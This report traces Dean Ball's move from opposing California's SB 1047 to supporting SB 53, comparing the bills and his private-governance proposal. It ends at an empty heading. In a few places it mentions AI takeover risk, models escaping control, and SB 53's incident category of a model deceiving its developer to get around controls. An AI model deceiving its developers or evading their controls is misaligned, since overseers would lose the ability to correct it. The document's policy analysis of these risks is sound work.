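# Dean Ball on frontier AI regulation: from opposing SB 1047 to supporting SB 53

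## Dean Ball and the two California bills

Dean W. Ball is an American AI policy writer who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. In 2024 he was an early critic of Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models. In 2025 he supported Senate Bill 53, on the same subject and also by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

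Both bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, so both bills rely on a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of calculation used in training. The threshold in both bills is 10^26 operations (roughly, individual additions and multiplications). No model had reached that level when Wiener introduced SB 1047, according to *California's SB-1047* (2024), a summary of the bill by the law firm DLA Piper.

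### Where Ball worked

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Ball was then managing a program on state and local government at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. That week he attacked the bill in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a *Hyperdimensional* post in which he noted that he was not writing on behalf of Hoover or Stanford. He moved to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, at the start of April, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute (AHI), where he sits on the board. He was still at Mercatus in the fall, when he discussed the veto on Lawfare's podcast. While there, he was also a nonresident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, according to his Federation of American Scientists profile.

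Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on August 11, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. In his *Biography*, he describes himself as the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. He returned to FAI as a senior fellow the day he announced his departure, and he has also been a policy fellow at Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made him a visiting fellow in March 2026.

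In June 2026 OpenAI hired Ball to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, starting July 6 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). He reports to Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. Ball said the team's work would include governance inside the company and proposals for legislation, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI taps Trump's former AI adviser* (2026), and he kept his FAI fellowship.

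OpenAI, which SB 53 regulates, hired Ball almost nine months after Newsom signed the bill. The job is a clear conflict of interest, but it matters mostly for interpreting what he now says about his earlier positions. His White House job does little to explain his support for SB 53. He had left a month before the Legislature passed the bill, and, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the federal government has since tried to penalize states that regulate AI.

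Ball also advises METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Groups like these could gain work or influence from laws that mandate outside audits. But his positions ran counter to that interest, since he opposed SB 1047, whose final version mandated audits, and supported SB 53, which does not.

### SB 1047 as introduced

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) aimed to prevent a short list of disasters labeled "critical harm." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage; damage on that scale by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a crime for a human; and other threats of comparable severity.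 A model had a "hazardous capability" if it would make any of these significantly easier to cause.

The main duty applied before training, when a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination." This meant that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and account for later modifications, including fine-tuning (further training on new data) by outside experts that would bring out new capabilities. The determination was easier to make for a model that would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than one already known to be safe. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury.

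A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it met certain conditions. It needed strong cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down completely. It had to follow industry practice and guidance from federal and state agencies and standards bodies. It also had to write a safety framework, this report's term for a document on how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. (SB 1047 called it a "safety and security protocol.") If an unreasonable risk of critical harm still remained, the developer could not begin training. After training, it had to test the model, and a similar rule restricted its release.

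The bill also covered models trained with computing power below the threshold if they could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. Ball read this clause as covering startups. The bill required companies that ran large computing clusters to collect the identity, payment details and internet addresses of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to ask what the customer intended to do with it.

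The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A court could order the developer to delete the model in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### What changed by August 2024

SB 1047 went through ten amended versions in the Legislature, by FastDemocracy's count in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Amendments had begun to soften the bill by its first committee hearing, in April. Under that version, a developer that made a good-faith mistake in its safety determination would count as compliant if it promptly reported the mistake and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2024).

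Some changes made the bill stricter. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly outside audits from 2028, and the final text required them from 2026. The committee also proposed removing the "limited duty exemption" (the successor to the positive safety determination), which would have let a developer avoid the main duties by certifying that its model was safe.

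The largest revision came in August. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, whose main tasks passed to an existing state agency under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. They limited civil penalties against developers to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," the ordinary standard of negligence law, which requires the precautions a sensible person would take.

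The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also had a narrower scope. It dropped the benchmark clause and covered a model only if it passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Fine-tuning a covered model brought a company under the law only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million in computing power. So several provisions that Ball attacked in February were gone by the time the Legislature voted. The final August text is the fairer comparison with SB 53 when judging his change of position.

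The bill was still demanding. Before training a model, a developer had to have cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a safety framework in place. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a lawsuit, a court would weigh the quality of the developer's safety framework, how it compared with those of similar companies, how closely the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was decisive, so a company could follow its own framework fully and still lose.

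The final version also strengthened whistleblower protection. Employees and contractors could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner even if their employer had broken no law.

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments 30–9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### The veto and the working group

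In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted any framework to be based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

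He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to get that evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on June 17.

The report is the main link between the two bills, though the working group did not write SB 53 or endorse it. Wiener had introduced the new bill on January 7, five months before the final report, and his press release *What They Are Saying* acknowledges that the report backs no specific legislation. The legislative committee describes SB 53 as taking up some of the report's recommendations. The clearest is that AI developers should publish their risk assessments, which the working group supported by pointing to tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about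 smoking and cancer. The group also proposed requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting others report them voluntarily, and SB 53 has a channel for both. It advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. SB 53 accordingly leaves out risks from information already public in much the same form.

SB 53 is weaker than the report on updating the thresholds. The working group wanted a mechanism for changing them, and for replacing compute as the measure if it stopped being a good indicator of danger. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend such changes each year, and the Legislature has to enact them.

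SB 53 also did little about Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. It uses the same compute threshold and reserves its heavier duties for the richest companies. But it places a much lighter burden on the companies it covers than SB 1047 would have.

### SB 53

The Assembly passed SB 53 59–7 on September 12, 2025, and the Senate gave final approval 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous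 year. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which it calls a "frontier AI framework." The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The law does not set the content of these policies, so a company largely writes its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them.

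These risks are "catastrophic", meaning that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller companies must give basic information, such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default.

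All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has been harmed. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts even without harm if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

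SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. The final SB 1047 would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million. Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

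The Legislature added some of this restraint in the last months before passage. It removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly committee.

The table sets the three texts side by side.

| | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
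|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models above 10^26 operations, or with similar performance | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost; some fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| **Before training** | Positive safety determination, or else safeguards, shutdown capability and a safety framework | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability and a safety framework; reasonable care | No separate duty |
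| **Before release** | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Risk assessment and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Transparency report, at or before release |
| **Outside audits** | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| **Regulator** | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models, within the Government Operations Agency | No new body; Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
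| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| **Customer checks by data centers** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Employees who report violations | Employees and contractors who report violations or unreasonable risk | Employees in risk-related jobs who report violations or catastrophic danger |
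| **Penalties for developers** | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30%; damages; perjury for false certification | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, only after harm or imminent threat; damages | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |

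## Why Ball opposed SB 1047

Most of Ball's objections to SB 1047 depend on his judgment, published before the bill existed, that AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Let's Talk About AI 'X-Risk'*, his first *Hyperdimensional* essay, which AHI dates to January 11, 2024, he granted several points to people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity: nobody understood why large language models worked so well, the models developed abilities their makers had not foreseen, and future systems might automate AI research and so improve themselves. He still thought human extinction was "extremely unlikely."

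Ball's main reason was that he thought people who feared an AI takeover overrated intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays Go at a superhuman level, but a Go player sees the whole board and the rules never change. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Ball argued that information in real life is incomplete and scattered, and he doubted that more computing power would solve this problem. He also argued that an AI seeking conquest would need physical tools such as weapons, and that people would notice it acquiring them and could destroy its data centers. A reader replied under the essay that the usual argument does not assume that intelligence creates an urge to dominate. The reader argued that a very capable system with a faulty goal would be dangerous enough, and that even a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing control would justify a lot of testing. Ball partly accepted that logic. He called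 the risk minuscule but wanted the federal government to know where the largest AI data centers were and broadly what they were doing.

In *AI Biorisk*, published shortly before Wiener introduced the bill, Ball took a similar view of biological weapons. He argued that a language model trained on the internet was unlikely to give an attacker much information that was not already online. Making a weapon also takes equipment, practical skill and repeated experiments, and he thought anyone capable of all that probably did not need AI. He cited a study by RAND (2024), which found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans that people made with and without language models. But RAND did not measure how far the models were from being useful, so its result was better evidence about the models it tested than about the future ones that SB 1047 targeted. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*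 (2024), a review from that December, called existing studies "nascent" and often speculative. According to *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, the situation has changed quickly since then. Ball later told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that AI-assisted bioweapons research was "a real threat model, obviously."

Ball wanted government to control the physical steps instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. He thought software spread too easily to regulate this way, and that keeping dangerous models from a determined attacker would take something like China's internet firewall. He also favored identity checks on data center customers. SB 1047 included them, but in August he listed them among the many tasks that made the bill too sprawling.

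### Ruling out misuse

Ball thought no developer of a general-purpose tool could make the safety determination that the February bill called for before training. Whether an attack on a water plant succeeds depends partly on the plant's defenses. Developers could forecast a model's benchmark scores before training it, but not all of its specific capabilities.

His example in *Hyperdimensional* was a phishing email. A hacker with poor English tells a language model that he is the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and needs all employees to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished message, and the hacker adds a malicious link, fakes the real director's address and sends it. When Ball tried this with GPT-4, it wrote the email. In April the economics blog Marginal Revolution published an email from him, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024), in which he said such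 a use would "quite possibly" count under the bill. He also asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

The password-reset email example shows that a model cannot detect its users' intentions, but it fits the bill's definition of a hazardous capability badly. Under the bill, a capability was hazardous only if it made a disaster on the scale of a $500 million cyberattack significantly easier to cause. Anyone with decent English can write a password-reset email, and so could GPT-4, which Ball thought might fall below the compute threshold.

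Another critic, Quintin Pope, made a stronger version of this argument. The FBI put cybercrime losses in 2023 at about $12.5 billion. Pope argued that if 5 percent of criminals used the best open model available, attacks involving it would cause more than $500 million in damage, even if the model made none of them worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, quoted this in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024). He replied that scattered fraud did not count, because the bill required an attack on critical infrastructure or something comparably severe, but he suggested wording to make this clear. He also found a real flaw in the bill, which compared a world with frontier models to a world without any, so a model that merely made a criminal's office work faster might count as dangerous. He wanted the baseline to be models already known to be safe.

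The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. This exclusion plainly applied to a model that repeated a library book. It applied less clearly to Ball's example of a phishing email, which would be newly written, but the bill also required that the model have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Ball still worried about proof. In an August debate, he said that after a cyberattack, investigators might know that the attacker had used GPT-4 but not what he had asked it. He also said that a single judge might end up setting the national standard for what counted as enabling.

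Ball and Mowshowitz also disagreed about what the bill required before training. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024), Mowshowitz called the safety determination an "escape clause," because a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model and certify it afterward. Ball answered in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that such a developer first had to meet a long list of requirements. Both descriptions are accurate. Mowshowitz agreed that a developer probably could not know in advance whether a model worth training was safe, but saw this as a reason for precautions. The final bill dropped the safety determination.

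### The felony claim

Ball wrote in February that, because of the bill's perjury penalty, a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony." He wrote in his rebuttal to Mowshowitz that such a developer risked four years in jail.

The perjury argument was Ball's weakest. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that to commit perjury in California, a person must willfully state something they know is false. Wiener said that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model would not qualify. Perjury prosecutions are also rare. Mowshowitz put the federal total at 300 to 400 a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases. Ball himself asked in the rebuttal how an uncertain claim about the future could be knowingly false, then said that he would read the bill as written. But the bill as written used the word "perjury",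 so the legal definition would apply.

Brookings noted that some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against a company. This narrower worry was more reasonable. The August amendments replaced the perjury clause with ordinary civil liability for lying to the government.

### How a regulator might drift

Ball made his most developed argument in June, in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He began by assuming that AI will eventually threaten the interests of powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups and from the politicians who depend on them.

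He then imagined working at the Frontier Model Division, the regulator in early versions of the bill. Few catastrophic risks appear, and the staff need to prove their worth. Parents start to homeschool their children with AI or send them to cheaper private schools that use it. Public schools lose students, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators, who turn to the Division because it knows about the frontier models doing the teaching. The Division has no authority over education, but it holds many safety certifications and can question whether they provide the assurance that the law requires. It sends a letter, perhaps followed by a subpoena or a lawsuit, and the legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers. Ball added that the Division could already change the compute threshold for fine-tuned models at will, with no minimum cost, and so might extend its reach to products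 for schools or law firms.

The lawsuit is the weak point in this story, because a court would have to accept that a tutoring product posed a risk of something like mass casualties. The agency would need a new law to regulate classrooms openly, and a legislature that wants to protect teachers can pass one whether or not a Frontier Model Division exists. A reader commented under the essay that, without an agency, politicians would respond to the first AI scandal with a hastier and broader law. Mowshowitz accepted that any rule brings some regulatory capture, but he objected to judging a bill as though hostile officials would always use it as destructively as possible.

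The August amendments abolished the Division, but Ball wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that it survived "in all but name," because its successor, the Board of Frontier Models, could issue guidelines that companies would have to treat as rules. He was milder in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a debate on Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Nathan Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill. There he called the bill "very much improved" and said he was now significantly less worried about this. He also described an opposite danger. The board would sit inside an agency that handles matters such as personnel and IT for the state government, and its staff might publish vague memos that companies with far more expertise would treat as a box-checking exercise, until everyone grew complacent and something went badly wrong.

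### Standards that did not exist

Ball also objected that the bill enforced safety standards nobody had written. The February text told developers to follow guidance from many sources, and he asked what would happen when those sources contradicted one another. Mowshowitz replied that only "applicable" standards counted and that courts do not demand the impossible.

The August text relied mainly on "reasonable care" instead, a standard with centuries of precedent, as Brookings observed. But Calvin conceded in the August debate that nobody yet knew what it meant for a frontier developer. He called the vagueness "both a bug and a feature". He said the bill let companies design their own tests because they knew more about testing than the state did, and official guidance would help define the standard.

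Ball wanted developers to have more certainty about their liability. He thought a letter from the AI company Anthropic was sensible, and he read the company's proposal as making a developer's liability depend largely on how its safety plan compared with those of its peers. The final bill made the plan one factor among several. Ball feared that the result would be "in essence, strict liability," under which a developer pays for harm however careful it has been. That overstates the problem, since reasonable care remained a defense, but a company could not know beforehand whether a jury would find its precautions reasonable.

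### Open-source models

Ball warned in his February post that SB 1047 would "effectively outlaw" new open-source AI models, which anyone can download, run privately and modify. Mowshowitz pointed out that most open models are adaptations of other models, and that the bill placed responsibility for them on the original developer. In the rebuttal, Ball admitted that he should have said foundation models, the large models that others adapt. The bill's shutdown requirement also covered only copies that the developer controlled.

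Ball objected to holding a company that released an open model responsible for what strangers did with it. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and accepted that a jury might therefore find an unrestricted release careless. Mowshowitz asked why the law should permit the release of a highly capable model that anyone could cheaply make dangerous. So some of the bill's supporters largely agreed with Ball that it could restrict the most powerful future open models, and thought that it should. Ball believed that open models would benefit innovation, competition and safety, and that software had flourished partly because developers could waive liability for what they released.

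Labenz, who supported the final bill, thought the $10 million threshold for making fine-tuners responsible was too high and could be unfair to Meta. Ball complained that developers would also have to write to the attorney general every year about how their safety plans might fall short. He argued that for an open model, this would amount to confessing that it was less secure than a closed one.

### Compute thresholds

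In *AI Biorisk*, Ball had argued that compute thresholds become outdated because developers keep getting the same performance from less computation. The French startup Mistral had recently matched GPT-3.5 with a model about a quarter of the size. He asked whether the threshold should fall by 10 percent if a better design cut the computation needed by 10 percent. He also doubted that anyone could choose a sensible threshold without knowing which capabilities were dangerous.

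Ball objected that a fixed computing threshold would miss efficient models. The benchmark clause in the first version of SB 1047 partly solved this problem, but he also opposed that clause because it would cover startups. These objections are in tension, because a performance test that catches efficient models also covers the small companies that build them. Mowshowitz preferred to cover those companies, since a model trained with less computing power is no less capable of harm.

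The Legislature dropped the clause and added the $100 million minimum. According to Calvin, online commentators had pointed out that without the minimum, cheaper computing would bring more and more developers under the law. The changes met Ball's concern about startups but didn't address efficient models.

### The burden of proof

In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball wrote that his main criticisms were still the regulator, the missing standards and the burden on open models, but he also had new ones. The bill required developers to publish their safety plans, with redactions, and give the attorney general an unredacted copy. Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers can involve classified information, so a company that had worked with the federal government on them might have to break federal law to obey California's. The bill also required weapons experts on the new board, which Ball took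 as a sign that the federal government should do the whole job. Calvin agreed that a federal law would have advantages, but he did not expect Congress to act in time and noted that Congress could override California whenever it chose.

Ball's broadest argument was that the bill's supporters had not met their burden of proof. He argued that software had thrived because anyone could release it without permission and with little fear of lawsuits. He called SB 1047 a "light attack" on those conditions, but still a radical step. He wanted strong evidence that AI would become dramatically more capable within five to ten years to justify it, and he told Calvin that he was "not convinced either way." He wrote in the August post that policy "should react to known facts" and that he would update his views if new evidence came.

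His standard for evidence is less clear. In May, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, Ball said that there had been no AI Chernobyl and that he would rather wait for at least one concrete example of a major problem. By August he was asking for less, saying that the conversation would change and Congress would act if OpenAI's next model did something that frightened people.

Calvin replied that the bill made sense even for people unsure how powerful AI would become. Safety plans and whistleblower protections would burden developers little, and if the disasters never happened, developers would not be liable for them. He also warned that a government that waited for a scare might respond with something like the Patriot Act, drafted quickly by a few national security officials. Ball agreed that this was the major trade-off of his approach. Ball did not oppose every part of the bill.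 After the veto, he told Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was a good idea. He also told Calvin that a simplified federal version of SB 1047 "could basically get the job done" for the next few years.

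## What Ball proposed instead: disclosure, private governance and the federal plan

The day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball suggested considering the bill's proposals separately. In the *Hyperdimensional* post *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called the veto wise because the bill had tried to do too much. It covered liability, customer checks at data centers, a new auditing industry, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He thought the public had seriously debated only the liability rules. He asked whether there should be audits for frontier models, protections for whistleblowers at AI labs, or some kind of transparency requirement, and he bet that serious work on any one of these would produce "something sensible."

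Ball also worried about what might replace the bill. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored how people used AI, and Ball feared that lawmakers would now regulate each use, for example by making businesses file an assessment whenever AI played a part in a "high stakes" decision. He expected such terms to expand to cover most of the economy, since the official definition of "critical infrastructure" already included casinos and ballparks. He also feared that disappointed safety advocates would join unions and anti-disinformation campaigners in backing a much larger bill, and urged the advocates to look for common ground with technology optimists like himself.

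### Four disclosure measures

Two weeks later Ball published an example of such common ground in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). He wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI who now ran the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. The two still disagreed about SB 1047, but both were deeply unsure how capable AI would become and thought a few companies held too much of the relevant knowledge.

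They proposed that a lab tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in the lab's own safety plan. The lab would not have to reveal how it had achieved this, and the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the lab. Labs would also publish the goals and principles they trained their models to follow, as Anthropic had done with its constitution for Claude and OpenAI with its Model Spec, so that users could tell whether odd behavior was intended. Third, labs would publish safety cases, which are written arguments that a model will follow its intended goals or at least will not cause a catastrophe. A lab could redact trade secrets and would not need a regulator to approve the document.

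They took SB 1047 as the starting point for the fourth measure, whistleblower protection. They thought the final bill's protections had "ended up reasonably close to the ideal," especially for employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks. SB 53 later protected a narrower group of workers.

Ball and Kokotajlo called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation and more likely to win wide support. They argued that an uninformed public could pass clueless laws or fail to act when action was necessary, and that disclosure would reduce both risks. Disclosure rules also fit Ball's earlier demand that policy react to known facts, because they would produce such facts. Mowshowitz called the essay "very good" in *AI #86*.

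The measures have a low downside, but they also do little to restrain labs. A lab that published an alarming safety case could release the model anyway, and a lab that defined "major capability" narrowly would have little to announce. The measures also left out the government's own projects. When a reader of a later Hyperdimensional post asked to whom the labs would be transparent, and whether military and intelligence projects would be exempt, Ball replied, "To the public, and correct."

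### How private governance would work

Disclosure does not settle who decides whether a lab's precautions are good enough. Ball did not want a state agency or a jury to decide, so in April 2025 he proposed private governance, in which private expert bodies oversee AI developers and government authorizes and supervises those bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits "Regulatory Markets," a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, as one of its largest inspirations. Hadfield and Clark proposed that government license several private regulators, which would compete for clients. Their system would require companies to choose a regulator, but Ball's version would make this optional.

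A legislature would first create a commission. In a federal version, its members would include officials such as the head of the national standards agency, and people appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would license private bodies that had technical and legal expertise and were independent of the industry. It would have no broad power to write rules, because Ball wanted to prevent the kind of mission creep he had feared from SB 1047's regulator.

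A licensed body would publish safety and security standards. A developer that opted in would have to meet them and undergo an audit every year. In return, it would get a safe harbor, meaning legal protection, from tort lawsuits, in which injured people sue for damages. The protection would apply only when someone else had misused the developer's model. If a model escaped from the developer's own computers and defrauded people, the victims could still sue.

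A developer could lose its protection in three ways:

- The private body could withdraw it because the developer had broken the standards.
- It would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- The commission could revoke the private body's license for negligence, such as ignoring violations, and every developer under that body would then lose its safe harbor.

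Ball developed the plan partly as a fellow at Fathom, which was exploring similar policies and might pursue them in state legislatures. He disclosed this in an earlier Hyperdimensional post, where he said he had not drafted or reviewed any bills. The version in that post was broader because it shielded certified developers from all tort liability in a participating state.

Ball preferred private bodies partly for practical reasons. He thought government agencies adopted new technology too slowly to use AI to oversee AI, and that Congress might underfund even a popular agency. He pointed to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls had bipartisan support, but the bureau lacked funds and used outdated computer systems. He also asked why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere accept one in regulation. With several overseers, one might specialize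 in open models and another might develop cheaper automated audits.

Ball argued for the safe harbor by comparing AI with other basic technologies. He thought holding AI developers responsible for everything people do with machine intelligence would be as strange as letting victims of telephone fraud sue the phone company. In the Hyperdimensional post, he wrote that a year earlier he would not have counted tort liability among the major risks to AI innovation, but now ranked it among the most severe. He added that liability could discourage honesty, because a developer that discovers an unlikely danger that is expensive to fix may keep quiet so that it can later tell a court the harm was not foreseeable.

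The comparison with phone companies is imperfect. Phone companies do not screen calls for criminal plans, but Ball's paper lists monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick as tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Ball also acknowledged that many of the industries with such protection are heavily regulated. The analogy therefore supports replacing lawsuits with oversight only if the oversight works.

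### Would developers choose lenient overseers?

A developer that chooses its own overseer has an obvious reason to pick a lenient one. Ball's answer was a group penalty, which he illustrated with two imaginary companies, "Ganthropic" and "BlopenAI," under the same lax overseer. Ganthropic is short of computing power and skips an expensive defense against a well-known attack, and the overseer informally agrees to overlook this. An attacker then steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. The commission revokes the overseer's license, and both companies lose their safe harbor. BlopenAI did nothing wrong and can find another overseer, but Ganthropic may struggle to. Ball argued that this risk would lead careful companies to avoid lax overseers.

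The threat of losing a license is real, but a commission might hesitate to carry it out when it is most needed. If every large developer joined one lenient body, revoking that body's license would expose the whole American industry to lawsuits at once. Ball called the penalty a "blunt instrument" and meant the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. He also does not say in his paper whether a developer would lose protection for harm that had already happened. If it would lose protection only for future harm, a company could benefit from a lax overseer until something went wrong, then switch to another.

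Staffing is a related problem, because many people qualified to audit frontier labs have worked at one and may own shares in it. Ball suggested requiring them to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the overseers' boards, or limiting the proportion of staff from industry.

Other critics worried about the effects on liability and government. A reader of the post thought a full exemption went too far, because no set of standards could cover every risk and the fear of being sued makes companies look for risks that regulators miss. An article in The Dispatch pointed out that developers have no reason to opt in unless they fear lawsuits, so fixing the problems with liability law that Ball complained about would undermine the scheme. The article also warned that governments would lose touch with the technology if private bodies did the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation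 (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts a gradual handover to private assurers once a healthy market exists, but wants government to keep the power to act when they fail. Ball's commission could shut down a failing overseer but could not give orders to a developer.

### A $600 million cyberattack

A hypothetical case helps show how the three approaches differ. Suppose a hacker uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a power grid's control software and write code to exploit it. Nobody is hurt, but the attack causes $600 million in damage. The model cost $200 million in computing power, and its developer earns billions of dollars a year.

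Under the final SB 1047, the attack would be a critical harm if the model had materially enabled it, because the target was critical infrastructure and the damage exceeded $500 million. If the developer had failed to take reasonable care, the attorney general could sue it for damages and a penalty of up to $20 million, or 10 percent of the computing cost. Victims could also sue for negligence.

SB 53 would do much less. It counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so the developer probably would not have to report the attack. The state could fine the developer up to $1 million per violation if it had broken its own safety framework. The victims could still sue under existing negligence law, but the court would have to decide without SB 1047's list of factors what care a frontier developer owes.

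With private governance, the outcome depends on whether the developer had opted in. If it had, the victims would have to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence to win against it, rather than ordinary carelessness. Failing that, they could sue only the hacker, who is unlikely to have $600 million. The commission might revoke the overseer's license, but that would not compensate anyone.

Ball knew that suing a criminal does little for victims. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, he joked about suing Al-Qaeda after a pandemic, and said that AI companies still had a responsibility to reduce well-known dangers. His plan tries to enforce that responsibility through audits before any harm occurs. Victims would give up a lawsuit in exchange for a lower risk of harm, and nobody yet knows how much the audits would reduce that risk.

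The paper also offers a compromise in which lawmakers could limit the safe harbor to incidents that cause less than a set amount of damage, such as $500 million. Above that threshold, they could either remove the protection or presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let the victims try to prove otherwise. The grid operator's customers would then have a case. But a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit could begin, and a dispute over whether it was $480 million or $600 million might decide whether the safe harbor applied. The compromise would also send the largest disasters back to juries, whose technical judgment Ball distrusted.

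### The AI Action Plan

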